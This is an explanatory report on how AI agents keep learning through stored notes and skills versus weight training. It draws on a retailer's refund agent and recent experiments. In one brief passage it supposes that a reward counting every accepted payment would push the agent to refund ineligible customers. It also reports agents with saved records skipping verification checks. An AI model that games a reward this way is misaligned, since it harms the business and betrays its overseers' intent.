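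2. **Attach a check.** Each check needs a few lookups and no model call, but somebody has to write it and make sure it covers what matters. For skills, *From Registry to Repository* (2026) recommends alerts when the original version changes and regular tests of file paths, version numbers and scripts.
3. **Keep old versions.** Storage costs little. According to *MoM* (2026), a system that overwrites its entries can't recover from a wrong change, so it should keep replaced entries as a record of where the current ones came from. The search has to skip them, or the agent will find both return windows again.
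4. **Re-test on a schedule.** Running 50 past refunds with the store and 50 without it would cost about $40 if each used 100,000 input tokens. An employee also has to update the correct outcomes after every change of policy.
5. **Delete what nobody needs or may keep.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a deletion has to reach summaries, cached copies and search indexes made from the entry, and that the system must then rebuild what remains. If a customer asks the retailer to erase their data, deleting the transcript but not the note based on it isn't enough. Deletion also removes evidence that could later show why a note was wrong.

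Checks on a fixed schedule may be too infrequent when things change quickly. *ERRAND* (2026) tests agents in simulated worlds where they aren't told when something changes. With a fixed schedule, performance fell from 68.3% to 46.7% as changes became more frequent. A method that chose what to check within a limited budget stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. The retailer could re-test notes about payments and return dates every week and notes about polite wording once a year.

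Researchers have studied how to keep memories and skills correct much less than how to store and search them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing entries, but only 87 dealt with checking entries before use, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the decisions that a bad entry caused. None reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues do not claim the collection is complete, but they searched especially hard for work on the neglected stages, so the shortage is probably real.

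Rollback matters to the retailer because correcting a note doesn't bring back money the agent has already paid out. If the July note misled the agent throughout September, a database query can list every refund paid more than 14 days after delivery. No query can pick out the refunds caused by a wrong note about which kinds of damage are the customer's fault. To find those, the retailer needs a log of which notes the harness loaded in each session. Without that log, an employee would have to reread every conversation about a damaged product.

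## Adapting the weights instead: methods and costs

After a year of handling refunds, the retailer's agent might load 8,000 tokens of notes and procedures on every call, and somebody has to keep that text correct. The retailer could instead train the same lessons into the weights, θ in the policy π_θ(a | c). The agent would then split a mixed payment without a reminder in its context.

Companies usually adapt a model's weights after text-based methods have fallen short. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal type system appears in no public training data. Models given the right documents had an 11% pass rate on the company's coding test. Adding agents and tools raised it to around 60%, but each response then took about two minutes.

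Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, software computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model does badly, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Training methods define the loss differently, so they need different data.

### Copying good examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs demonstrations, which are complete records of refunds that an employee or a stronger model handled correctly. The loss is:

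loss = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over the tokens t of the demonstration

Here x is the context, y_t is the next token of the demonstration, and y_<t is the part before it. Suppose the demonstration sends £80 to the card, and the model gives "80" a probability of 15%. The token then adds 1.90 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.11.

SFT can teach a small model to do things it couldn't do before. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Before training, it completed no chain longer than one step. After SFT on a stronger agent's successful runs, it completed 40.0% of the three-step chains but only 6.7% of the ten-step ones.

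Long tasks are hard to learn by copying, partly because demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator gets into. An employee who knows about mixed payments never tries to send £120 to the card, so the demonstrations don't include the payments tool's error message. An agent that makes this mistake once is in a situation it hasn't trained on.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner actually reaches:

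1. Train the agent on the demonstrations.
2. Let the agent work, mistakes included.
3. Ask the expert for the right next action at each point the agent reached.
4. Add these corrections to the demonstrations, train on all of them, and go back to step 2.

According to their analysis, the errors of plain imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps in a task, while those of DAgger grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Step 3 is the expensive one because an employee would have to go through the agent's conversations action by action, although the refunds that employees already take over and correct would supply some of the answers.

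A stronger model can take the employee's place. In on-policy distillation, the student model trains on text it wrote itself (hence "on-policy"). A teacher model reads the student's attempt and computes a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that a strong enough teacher is often unavailable when the aim is to surpass existing models.

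### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a supply of tasks and a rule that scores the results. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts in the group. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

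Suppose the refund agent tries the £80 and £40 split eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in a failed attempt gets −0.25, including those that looked up the order correctly. The successful attempts contain the lookup too, so their positive advantages mostly offset this penalty, but only over many attempts.

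If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 17% of groups for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, and in 85% of groups for one that succeeds 2% of the time.

The reward also has to match what the retailer wants. If every payment the tool accepted counted as a success, training would push the agent towards refunding customers who had missed the return date, because the tool accepts those payments too. Jiang and colleagues say reinforcement learning is also harder to keep stable than SFT.

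### Learning from the error message

A reward of zero leaves out the most useful thing the payments tool returned, which was that the customer had paid only £80 by card. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method that Hübotter and colleagues introduce, trains on that text. One model plays two roles. As the student, it attempts the refund with only x in its context. As the teacher, it gets the feedback f as well and recomputes the probabilities along the student's attempt, without writing a new one. The advantage of a possible next token v is:

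A_t(v) = log [π_θ(v | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(v | x, y_<t)]

Here are some invented values for the split refund.

| Possible next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "120", as the amount | 80% | 4% | −3.0 |
| "80", as the amount | 15% | 90% | +1.8 |
| The order number, in the lookup | 99% | 99% | 0 |

Training therefore changes the amount but not the lookup. It also works when every attempt in the group has failed, as long as the failures produced some feedback.

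Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of recent programming contest problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. SDPO depends on the model's ability to learn from its context, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

Feedback doesn't always help a larger model either. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model with 120 billion weights learned to write fast code for graphics chips. It scored 26.3% when the teacher received the results of running the code and 30.4% when the teacher received only the task. The reward already carried detailed information, so the feedback may have added little. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones.

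The teacher can also read an expert's demonstration instead of an error message. This variant, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), needs the same data as SFT, but the student trains on its own responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's accuracy at using tools rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with SFT and to 70.6% with SDFT.

### Adapters

Training every weight would leave the retailer with a complete private copy of the model to store and run. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

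W′ = W + B · A

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million values. At rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so training sets 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 values, or about 1.6% as many. The adapter can change the matrix's output in only 32 independent directions, but that is usually enough. According to Jiang and colleagues, LoRA typically matches full fine-tuning while updating less than 1% of a model's weights.

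SFT, GRPO, SDPO and distillation can all train an adapter. If a model had 128 matrices of this size, a rank-32 adapter for all of them would contain 33.6 million values and take up about 67 MB. A provider could keep one copy of the shared weights in memory and load each customer's adapter when a request arrives. Adapters for 1,000 retailers would take up 67 GB, or twelve times that if the provider kept a year of monthly versions for rollback.

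### Training a model on its own notes

The retailer may already have its lessons in writing. Context distillation trains them in by using the model with the notes in its context as the teacher and the model without them as the student:

π_θ′(· | q) ≈ π_θ(· | C, q), for many practice questions q

C is the collection of notes, and θ′ denotes the weights after training. The method needs only the notes and some questions, without demonstrations or rewards. Training also copies any mistakes in the notes into the weights.

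Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, apply this idea without changing the model's own weights. When a model reads a text, it computes a set of numbers for every token and holds them in memory, in the KV cache. For a 128,000-token text, this cache takes up 84 GB in one Llama model with 70 billion weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a much smaller cache, called a Cartridge, to replace the one the text would produce.

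Their first attempt trained the cache to predict the text. The model could then recite the text perfectly but answered other questions about it badly. In the version that worked, the model first generates questions and answers about the text, and context distillation trains the cache on those conversations. On long-document tests, this matched the quality of loading the whole text while using 38.6 times less memory, and the hardware could serve 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

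A Cartridge can also be trained on a text too long for the context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with little written material, for a model that can read about 130,000 tokens at once. The model translated better with the Cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context.

Separately trained Cartridges work together, so the retailer could train one on its returns policy and another on its payment rules. But when the return window drops from 30 days to 14, the retailer has to retrain the returns Cartridge, because an employee can't open it and change the number.

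### Skills now, weights later

An agent can keep new lessons as text and train on its experience later. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a personal assistant. When the assistant fails, a model writes short skills based on the failures, and the harness loads them from then on. Meanwhile, the system collects newer attempts, has another model score them, and trains a LoRA adapter with GRPO on a cloud service. Swapping in new weights briefly interrupts the assistant, so training runs only when the user is probably away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in their calendar.

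The two kinds of learning can interfere with each other. Suppose the refund agent mishandles a mixed payment at 10:00 and by 10:05 has a skill that prevents the error. If that night's training included the 10:00 attempt, it would penalise the model for a mistake the agent no longer makes. MetaClaw labels every attempt with the version of the skill library in use and deletes older attempts from the training data whenever the library changes. A library that changed every hour would therefore leave very little training data.

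Xia and colleagues tested the system in two parts, on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. The work involved editing files under house rules, such as making a backup before changing anything.

| Model | What adapts | Average score, 30-day part | File tasks fully correct, 30-day part | Average score, 14-day part | File tasks fully correct, 14-day part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | Nothing | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
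| Kimi-K2.5 | Skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Skills and weights | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

In one task, the agent had to add a log entry with four fields. With skills, Kimi-K2.5 had the right date format in its instructions but still left out a field. After training, it filled in all four. Training made it slightly worse at multiple-choice questions.

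Xia and colleagues didn't test Kimi-K2.5 with training but without skills, so it is unclear how much the skills contributed after training. They also wrote the tasks, and the same few house rules came up day after day, which suits training. Five days of training brought Kimi-K2.5 roughly to GPT-5.2's starting performance, so a retailer that can rent a stronger model might get a similar gain by switching.

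### Forgetting and retesting

Hübotter and colleagues tested for catastrophic forgetting by measuring Qwen3-8B's other abilities before and after they trained it on programming problems.

| Training | Programming (trained) | Following format instructions | Creative writing | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
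| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

They conclude that on-policy methods do not suffer from catastrophic forgetting. Knowledge and formatting held up, but the creative writing score fell by about a fifth even with SDPO, and by more than a third with SFT. The refund agent spends much of its time writing to annoyed customers, so the retailer might well notice a similar loss.

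Repeated updates can do more damage to a model's existing abilities. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on tool use, then on financial questions, then on biology. The biology round raised the model's biology score by 20.6 points but lowered its score on the earlier tasks by 8.3 points. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters's LoRA-tuned models also got better at their target tasks while other abilities deteriorated.

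Changing a single fact is also difficult, because training can damage the model's knowledge of other facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes training Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia facts that had changed from one month to the next. With a form of SDFT, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A retailer that trained its agent on the 14-day return limit might find the agent applying 14 days to warranties.

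Retesting the agent after each update costs little in computing, but reading the results takes time. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives a price of $0.30 per million tokens for one trainable model. At that price, rerunning 500 past refunds at 100,000 input tokens each would cost $15. An employee who spent two minutes reading each result would need about 17 hours.

### Which models a customer can train

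An adapter contains corrections to one particular set of matrices, so it is useless on a different model. When the base model is retired, the retailer has to train a new adapter on its saved examples and may have to choose its training settings again. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company shut down its April 2025 GPT-4.1 nano model, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on 23 October 2026, about 18 months after the model's release.

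Customers who can still train OpenAI's models have few to choose from. Developers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that SFT was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI also shut down o4-mini in October.

Training services for open-weight models have also grown over the same period. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker started in 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, including Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and OpenAI's own open-weight GPT-OSS. They range from 4 billion to a trillion weights. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT and reinforcement learning on Qwen, GLM and Kimi. When Thinking Machines Lab released a new model of its own in November, customers could fine-tune it from the first day, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

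Training can be inexpensive. TrustList gives a training price of $1.50 per million tokens for Inkling 2 Small, so three passes over 2,000 refund conversations of 8,000 tokens each would cost $72. A complete project costs more because somebody has to prepare data, write tests and compare settings. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Inkling 2 Small did all of this by itself for a small Qwen model in 4 hours 17 minutes for $426. The trained model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower. Reinforcement learning also requires generating practice attempts. In Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use experiments, each run took about six hours on four high-end chips.

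### When training pays for itself

Suppose loading the 8,000 tokens of notes costs $0.50 per million tokens, which adds $0.004 to every call. A $400 training run that made the notes unnecessary would pay for itself after 100,000 calls, or 10,000 refunds at ten calls each, provided the trained agent was exactly as good.

The answer changes if the retailer has to keep updating the agent, because new products, new scams and a new returns policy may require another training run every month. The table compares the costs over a year.

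| Calls per month | Loading the notes | One training run | A training run every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $960 | $400 | $4,800 |
| 100,000 | $4,800 | $400 | $4,800 |
| 500,000 | $24,000 | $400 | $4,800 |

At 20,000 calls a month, a single training run recovers its cost after five months, but training every month costs five times as much as loading the notes. Monthly training breaks even only at 100,000 calls a month, or about 330 refunds a day.

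The true threshold is higher because lessons from the current month have to stay in the context until the next training run. If they average 1,000 tokens, training saves only 7,000 tokens a call, and the threshold rises to about 114,000 calls a month. Paying an employee $200 a month to check each new version raises it further, to about 171,000.

Discounts for repeated text matter even more. Providers often charge much less for text that appears unchanged at the start of every call, and on TrustList's price list the discount is 90%. That would cut the cost of loading the notes to $0.0004 a call, so a $400 run would need a million calls to pay for itself. Retrieval has a similar effect. If the agent loaded only the 500 tokens of notes a refund needs, at full price, the run would need 1.6 million calls to pay for itself.

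These calculations also assume equal quality, and a small difference in quality can outweigh the savings. If a wrong refund costs the retailer $50 on average, eight extra mistakes in 10,000 refunds would cancel the $400 saving, while eight fewer would pay for the training run even if it saved no tokens.

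## Memory and weight updates compared on the same tasks

The retailer can work out what notes and training cost, but it also needs to know which leads to more correct refunds. Researchers used to study memory and training mostly separately, with different models and tasks, which made the gains hard to compare. Several groups have now tried both on the same model and tasks. Memory did much better in some of these experiments, and training did in others.

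### Saved records and trained weights in four environments

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues published one of the most controlled comparisons of memory and weight updates, based on work done at Apple. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent fixed bugs in xarray, a Python library; did chores in simulated apps (AppWorld); took measurements in a simulated laboratory (ScienceWorld); and repaired faulty queries to a financial database (BIRD-Critic). Within each environment, the tasks vary but the code, apps, rooms or tables stay the same, just as the retailer's payments tool is the same for every refund.

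The agent took the tasks one at a time:

1. Sixteen copies of the agent attempt the task in parallel, with the same context and weights. The share that succeed is the score for that task.
2. The system learns from these attempts by saving records of them, by training the weights, or both.
3. The copies attempt the same task again, and the system learns from the new attempts too. These don't count towards the score.

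Each score therefore depends only on what the agent learned from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran every environment in five random orders and compared each method with the same agent when it kept nothing from earlier tasks.

The memory system put full records of past attempts into the context, up to about 76,000 tokens, without notes or search. That is enough room for nine refunds if each takes 8,000 tokens to record. The researchers tried four rules for choosing records, and the best one saved at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding when the space was full. To update the weights, they trained a LoRA adapter with either GRPO, which learns from scores, or SDPO, which also uses the text of the feedback.

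| What adapts | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, with SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, with GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context, with the best rule | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

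Saved records raised the average by 20.6 percentage points and GRPO alone by 8.2. The gain from records is slightly inflated because the best of four rules was picked after seeing the results, but even the worst rule reached 43.5%. GRPO beat the records only on the database, and only slightly. The database had about twice as many tasks as the other environments, so the adapter had longer to learn, and under one of the rules the space for records was full after about 16 of the 44 tasks.

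GRPO training on top of the best rule added 2.2 points on average, but it lowered the score in the apps. Each rule gave 20 comparisons, one for every environment and order, and under three of the four rules the agent with GRPO scored higher in 13 or 14 of them. Chance alone would produce at least 13 wins in 20 about 13% of the time, so this is modest evidence. GRPO helped most under the rule with the lowest average, which also saved failed attempts, adding 6.3 points and scoring higher in all 20 comparisons. In two larger environments, each tested in a single order, it added 6.4 and 4.3 points to the best rule.

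### How saved records led to skipped checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also counted the agents' actions in each attempt. In the apps, the agent with saved records almost stopped looking up documentation, since the old records showed which calls worked. It read less code in xarray and surveyed fewer rooms in the laboratory. On one laboratory task, it surveyed a room an average of 1.9 times per attempt and all 16 copies succeeded, while the copies trained with GRPO did so 5.1 times and five succeeded.

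Some of the steps it dropped were useful, though. In the database tasks, an agent can run a trial query before submitting its answer. By the last task in one of the orders, all the frozen copies and all the GRPO copies did this, but none of the copies with saved records did. A record of an earlier task can show how the tables are arranged, but not whether the current query returns the right rows.

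One task in the apps was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people, including the payer, and ask each roommate for their share. In one attempt, the agent with saved records read the bill but asked the three roommates for $31.25 each instead of $29.75. Because $31.25 is a quarter of $125, the agent may have copied the amount from an earlier bill. The refund agent could make the same mistake if its context held several records of an £80 and £40 split.

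With GRPO added, the agent kept the benefit of the records and went back to checking its work. On the electricity bill task, it calculated 119 / 4, requested $29.75 from each roommate and read the three requests back before finishing. All 16 copies succeeded, compared with 10 when the agent had records but no training, and 43.8% checked their changes before submitting, compared with 6.2%.

Training could have this effect because GRPO rewards successful attempts made with the saved records in context, so the model learns how to use them. If the failed attempts copied an old amount and the successful ones calculated a new one, copying becomes less likely. SDPO didn't restore the checks in the same way. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that its teacher, which sees a successful attempt or the feedback, may favour steps that skip exploration because it already has the information.

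This is only a correlation, since no experiment required or prevented the checks. In the database task where the GRPO copies all ran a trial query, they still failed because the grader required the rows in an order the question didn't specify. A harness could also require the checks without any training. For example, the retailer's harness could block every payment until the agent has looked up the order in the current session, which would cost much less than running GRPO. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test this.

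### Taking the combined agent apart

To test whether a combined agent keeps its lessons in the records, the adapter or both, the researchers took the finished agents from one task order and reran them on tasks they had already seen, once with the records deleted and once with the original weights. The complete agent did better than either part alone in all eight tests.

Which part helped more depended on the tasks. In xarray, under one of the rules, the complete agent succeeded 43.8% of the time, the adapter alone 32.1% and the records alone 23.6%. In the apps, the records alone kept most of the complete agent's performance, and the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model. The limited space for records is a likely reason for the difference. Attempts at xarray bugs are long, so under that rule the records covered only about three of the 21 earlier tasks, whereas the adapter had trained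 on all of them. The agents had seen all of these tasks before, so part of what the adapter kept may be memorised answers.

A retailer that trains an adapter while notes are in the context should test it again before deleting the notes. Moving saved records into a different environment raised success in xarray but lowered it in the apps.

### Puzzles that return with new inputs

Each scored task in Apple's experiment was new but came from a familiar environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent gets better at work unlike anything it has done. The benchmark in *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures familiar and new work separately.

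It uses puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, such as drawing a diagonal line from every coloured cell. The agent has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each of the 25 puzzles appears eight times over 200 rounds, always with a new grid and sometimes after a gap of more than 100 rounds.

The agent sees the grid and a label for the puzzle, but no examples of the rule. It has to buy what it needs from a budget of 16 points:

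- An example, meaning one input grid with its correct output, costs one point. The agent can buy up to eight.
- A wrong answer costs one point, and the eighth ends the round.
- A puzzle that the agent fails to solve costs all 16 points.

An agent that requests three examples and gives one wrong answer before solving the puzzle uses 4 points, or 25% of the budget, while an agent that remembers the rule can solve it without using any. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to count how often it had to ask an employee for help or had a payment rejected.

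After the 200 rounds, the researchers freeze whatever the agent has learned and give it two tests of 100 grids each. One has new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles. The other has 100 puzzles the agent has never met. On each test, the saving is:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the average share of the budget the agent uses, and U₀ is the share the same agent uses when its memory is wiped before each grid. If the wiped agent uses 40% and the agent with memory uses 10%, the saving S is 0.75. S_seen is the saving on familiar puzzles, and S_held is the saving on new ones. In the retailer example, S_seen corresponds to the saving on another customer with a card and a gift card, and S_held to the saving on the first customer who paid with loyalty points.

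Lenton and colleagues mostly tested two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, in an agent harness called prime-agent. They trained Qwen's weights using DAgger, with GLM as the expert.

| Model | What it keeps | S_seen | S_held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Whatever it saves in the harness unprompted | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen | The same, with expert guidance on what to save | 0.03 | −0.01 |
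| Qwen | Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Qwen | Only the examples it has bought | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| GLM | Whatever it saves in the harness unprompted | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM | The same, with expert guidance on what to save | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM | Only the examples it has bought | 0.44 | −0.02 |

The rows for examples come from a simple program outside the harness that stores every example the agent buys and shows it again for free when the puzzle returns. Both models saved more with this program than with the harness's own memory.

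The expert guidance was to write a Python program for each puzzle, test it on the examples the model had bought, save it in a folder, and run it first when the puzzle came back. Voyager used this method for Minecraft. With it, GLM saved 0.74 on familiar puzzles, and 0.75 and 0.62 when the researchers repeated the experiment from scratch. Its saving on new puzzles was within the range of chance, and only about 0.01 over the three runs, because a program for one rule doesn't solve a puzzle with another rule.

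General pieces of those programs might have carried over, because all the familiar puzzles' rules come from one library of 160 small functions. The researchers asked GLM to save reusable functions instead of whole solutions, but 21 of the 25 programs it saved were a single call to a function that contained the entire solution. They then gave it 131 functions from the real library. It used them on fewer than one grid in ten and needed no fewer examples on new puzzles, because even with the right functions it still had to request examples to find the rule.

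Only the trained weights produced a clear saving on new puzzles. Neither the guidance in Qwen's own context nor notes that GLM wrote for it saved a measurable amount. Part of the 0.29 saving came from fixing a problem specific to Qwen, which could hardly operate the harness before training. In its harness runs, 48% to 68% of the 200 rounds ended without a reply that the software could read as an action. It solved 18 of 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a plain loop with no tools. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so training taught it to use the harness and also made it better at the puzzles.

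### Why the harnesses lost what the agents had learned

GLM's own memories failed mainly because they weren't retrieved. It had saved a rule for each of the 25 puzzles, but prime-agent showed at most six saved entries at the start of a session, and chose them before the session's puzzle appeared. The retrieval rule μ in the *Memento-Skills* formula depends on the situation s, which this harness didn't have when it chose entries. Puzzles with a saved rule came back 154 times, and prime-agent showed GLM the rule in only 40 of those cases.

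| When the puzzle came back | Times | Examples bought per grid | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness showed the saved rule | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| The harness did not show it | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| No memory at all | 175 | 2.29 | 24.7% |

GLM solved all 40 grids when it could see its rule. When it couldn't, it spent nearly as much as an agent with no memory. It could have searched the store itself, but did so on only 43 of the 154 returns.

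The researchers tested prime-agent and two other harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and each harness lost the lessons at a different step. In prime-agent, a memory disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did in 600 sessions. The hermes-agent harness loaded its saved skills on nearly every return, but the skills mostly contained general advice about solving puzzles. In openclaw, the agent's own searches must turn up a memory several times before the harness copies it into the file that later sessions read, and no memory ever met that requirement.

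Some of this came from the test setup, in which several of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load and openclaw's memory search had no working service behind it. A shorter test with the search repaired gave the same outcome. Lenton also works for a company that builds agent systems, although none of the three harnesses is the company's own.

All three harnesses worked well once they had clear instructions. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to record anything useful after each puzzle, its savings on familiar puzzles were 0.42 in prime-agent but not measurable in the other two. With the expert guidance, its savings were between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three. A retailer that switches on a harness's memory feature should therefore check that a lesson from one session appears in the next one that needs it. It can give the agent a mixed payment, correct the agent, then start a new session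 with another mixed payment and read the context.

### Experiments that favour text

Well before Apple's study, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *GEPA* that rewriting a prompt could beat reinforcement learning. GEPA is the method that lost what it had learned when the type of task changed in the experiments by Chen, Huang and colleagues. It runs the current prompt on a few practice tasks and gives the attempts to a model, along with any text the scoring software produced, such as a compiler error. The model proposes a new prompt, and GEPA keeps it if it scores higher on the same tasks. GEPA also holds on to any prompt that is the best so far on at least one checking task, so it doesn't always start from the same one.

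GEPA's prompts beat GRPO by an average of 6%, and by up to 20%, on six benchmarks that included mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from several documents. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each benchmark, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer. Agrawal and colleagues argue that GRPO wastes information by reducing each attempt to a number, whereas an error message often explains what went wrong. The practice and test tasks were of the same kind, and nothing changed during the experiment, which suits a method that tunes one prompt.

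Facts also seem to be more useful in the context than in the weights. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) trained a small GPT-3 model on invented sentences that linked a description to a name. The model answered 99.9% of questions correctly when they went from description to name, as in training, but 0% when they went from name to description. With the sentences in the context, GPT-3 models of every size scored between 97% and 100% in both directions. A retailer's agent trained on "code R7 means the customer paid by gift card" might know what R7 means but be unable to name the code for gift cards.

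*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern with reversed statements made of nonsense words, and a strong one with simple logical arguments. Told that all X include Y and all Y include Z, a model concludes that all X include Z more reliably when the statements are in its context than when it has trained on them. A partial fix is to let the model draw conclusions from the facts in its context, then train it on those conclusions as well as the facts. This did better than ordinary training in both tests.

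### Experiments that favour training

Training outperformed memory by a wide margin in an experiment on Qwen3-8B in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). The model had to follow several rules in its instructions while another model, playing the user, pressured it to break them. A refund agent faces a milder version of this when a customer keeps arguing about a missed return date.

| Method | Rules kept at the end |
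|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% |
| Feedback on past conversations in the context | 24.1% |
| Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 49.0% |
| Training with SDPO | 75.2% |

Training also carried over to new conversations. After each group of 20 conversations, the researchers tested the model on the groups it hadn't seen yet. It followed the rules 61.2% of the time with SDPO and 28.3% of the time with feedback in the context.

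The in-context version may have been weaker than necessary. It kept the user's messages, verdicts and feedback from up to 20,000 tokens of past conversations, but not the model's replies, so the model had no record of a reply that had worked. By contrast, the agent in Apple's study had complete successful attempts in its context.

SDPO came first in this experiment and last in Apple's. One possible reason is that Fallah and colleagues reused each conversation for up to 50 training updates, while Mirtaheri and colleagues used each attempt only once with SDPO. When Fallah and colleagues discarded conversations almost at once, SDPO reached only 45.3%. The difference in tasks may also matter, because following a rule in one reply doesn't require any exploration that a teacher could discourage.

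CLaaS also learns from a single attempt per conversation, as a deployed agent must, whereas GRPO would need a copy of the environment so that the agent could try again.

### Different kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including GEPA, ACE's playbook of notes, SFT, SDFT and GRPO. It tests each method after every stage of learning, and no single method does best throughout.

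| What changes between stages | What did best | What happened to other methods |
|---|---|---|
| The type of work: using tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT, the only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA improved quickly on finance, then lost almost all of the gain during the biology stage |
| Facts on Wikipedia, from one month to the next | GRPO, with a small average gain of 1.6 points on changed facts and little damage to others | GEPA learned more of the changed facts but got worse on facts that had stayed the same |
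| Weak patterns in company reports over six years | SDFT, which was right about 62% of the time on later years, when guessing gives 50% | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on later years |
| A mailbox that the agent itself keeps altering | Both ACE and SFT helped, but on models of different sizes | Success fell towards zero on chains of ten actions |

Many of the Wikipedia edits, such as a reformatted list, didn't change any facts. After the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer did worse on the unchanged facts, so its halved score on them in the original test came largely from the data and the scoring. Under the revised test, most methods learned almost nothing, but GRPO still improved on the last month's facts. None of the eight methods stored facts separately and searched for the one it needed, which is how a retailer would normally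 handle a changed return window.

GRPO failed on the company reports because the rewards were mostly noise. A share price can fall just after a report full of good news, and GRPO then reinforces the wrong reading of that report. Rewards for refund decisions have a similar problem if the retailer bases them on customer ratings, since a customer who receives money they weren't owed will probably give five stars.

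### Does one explanation fit?

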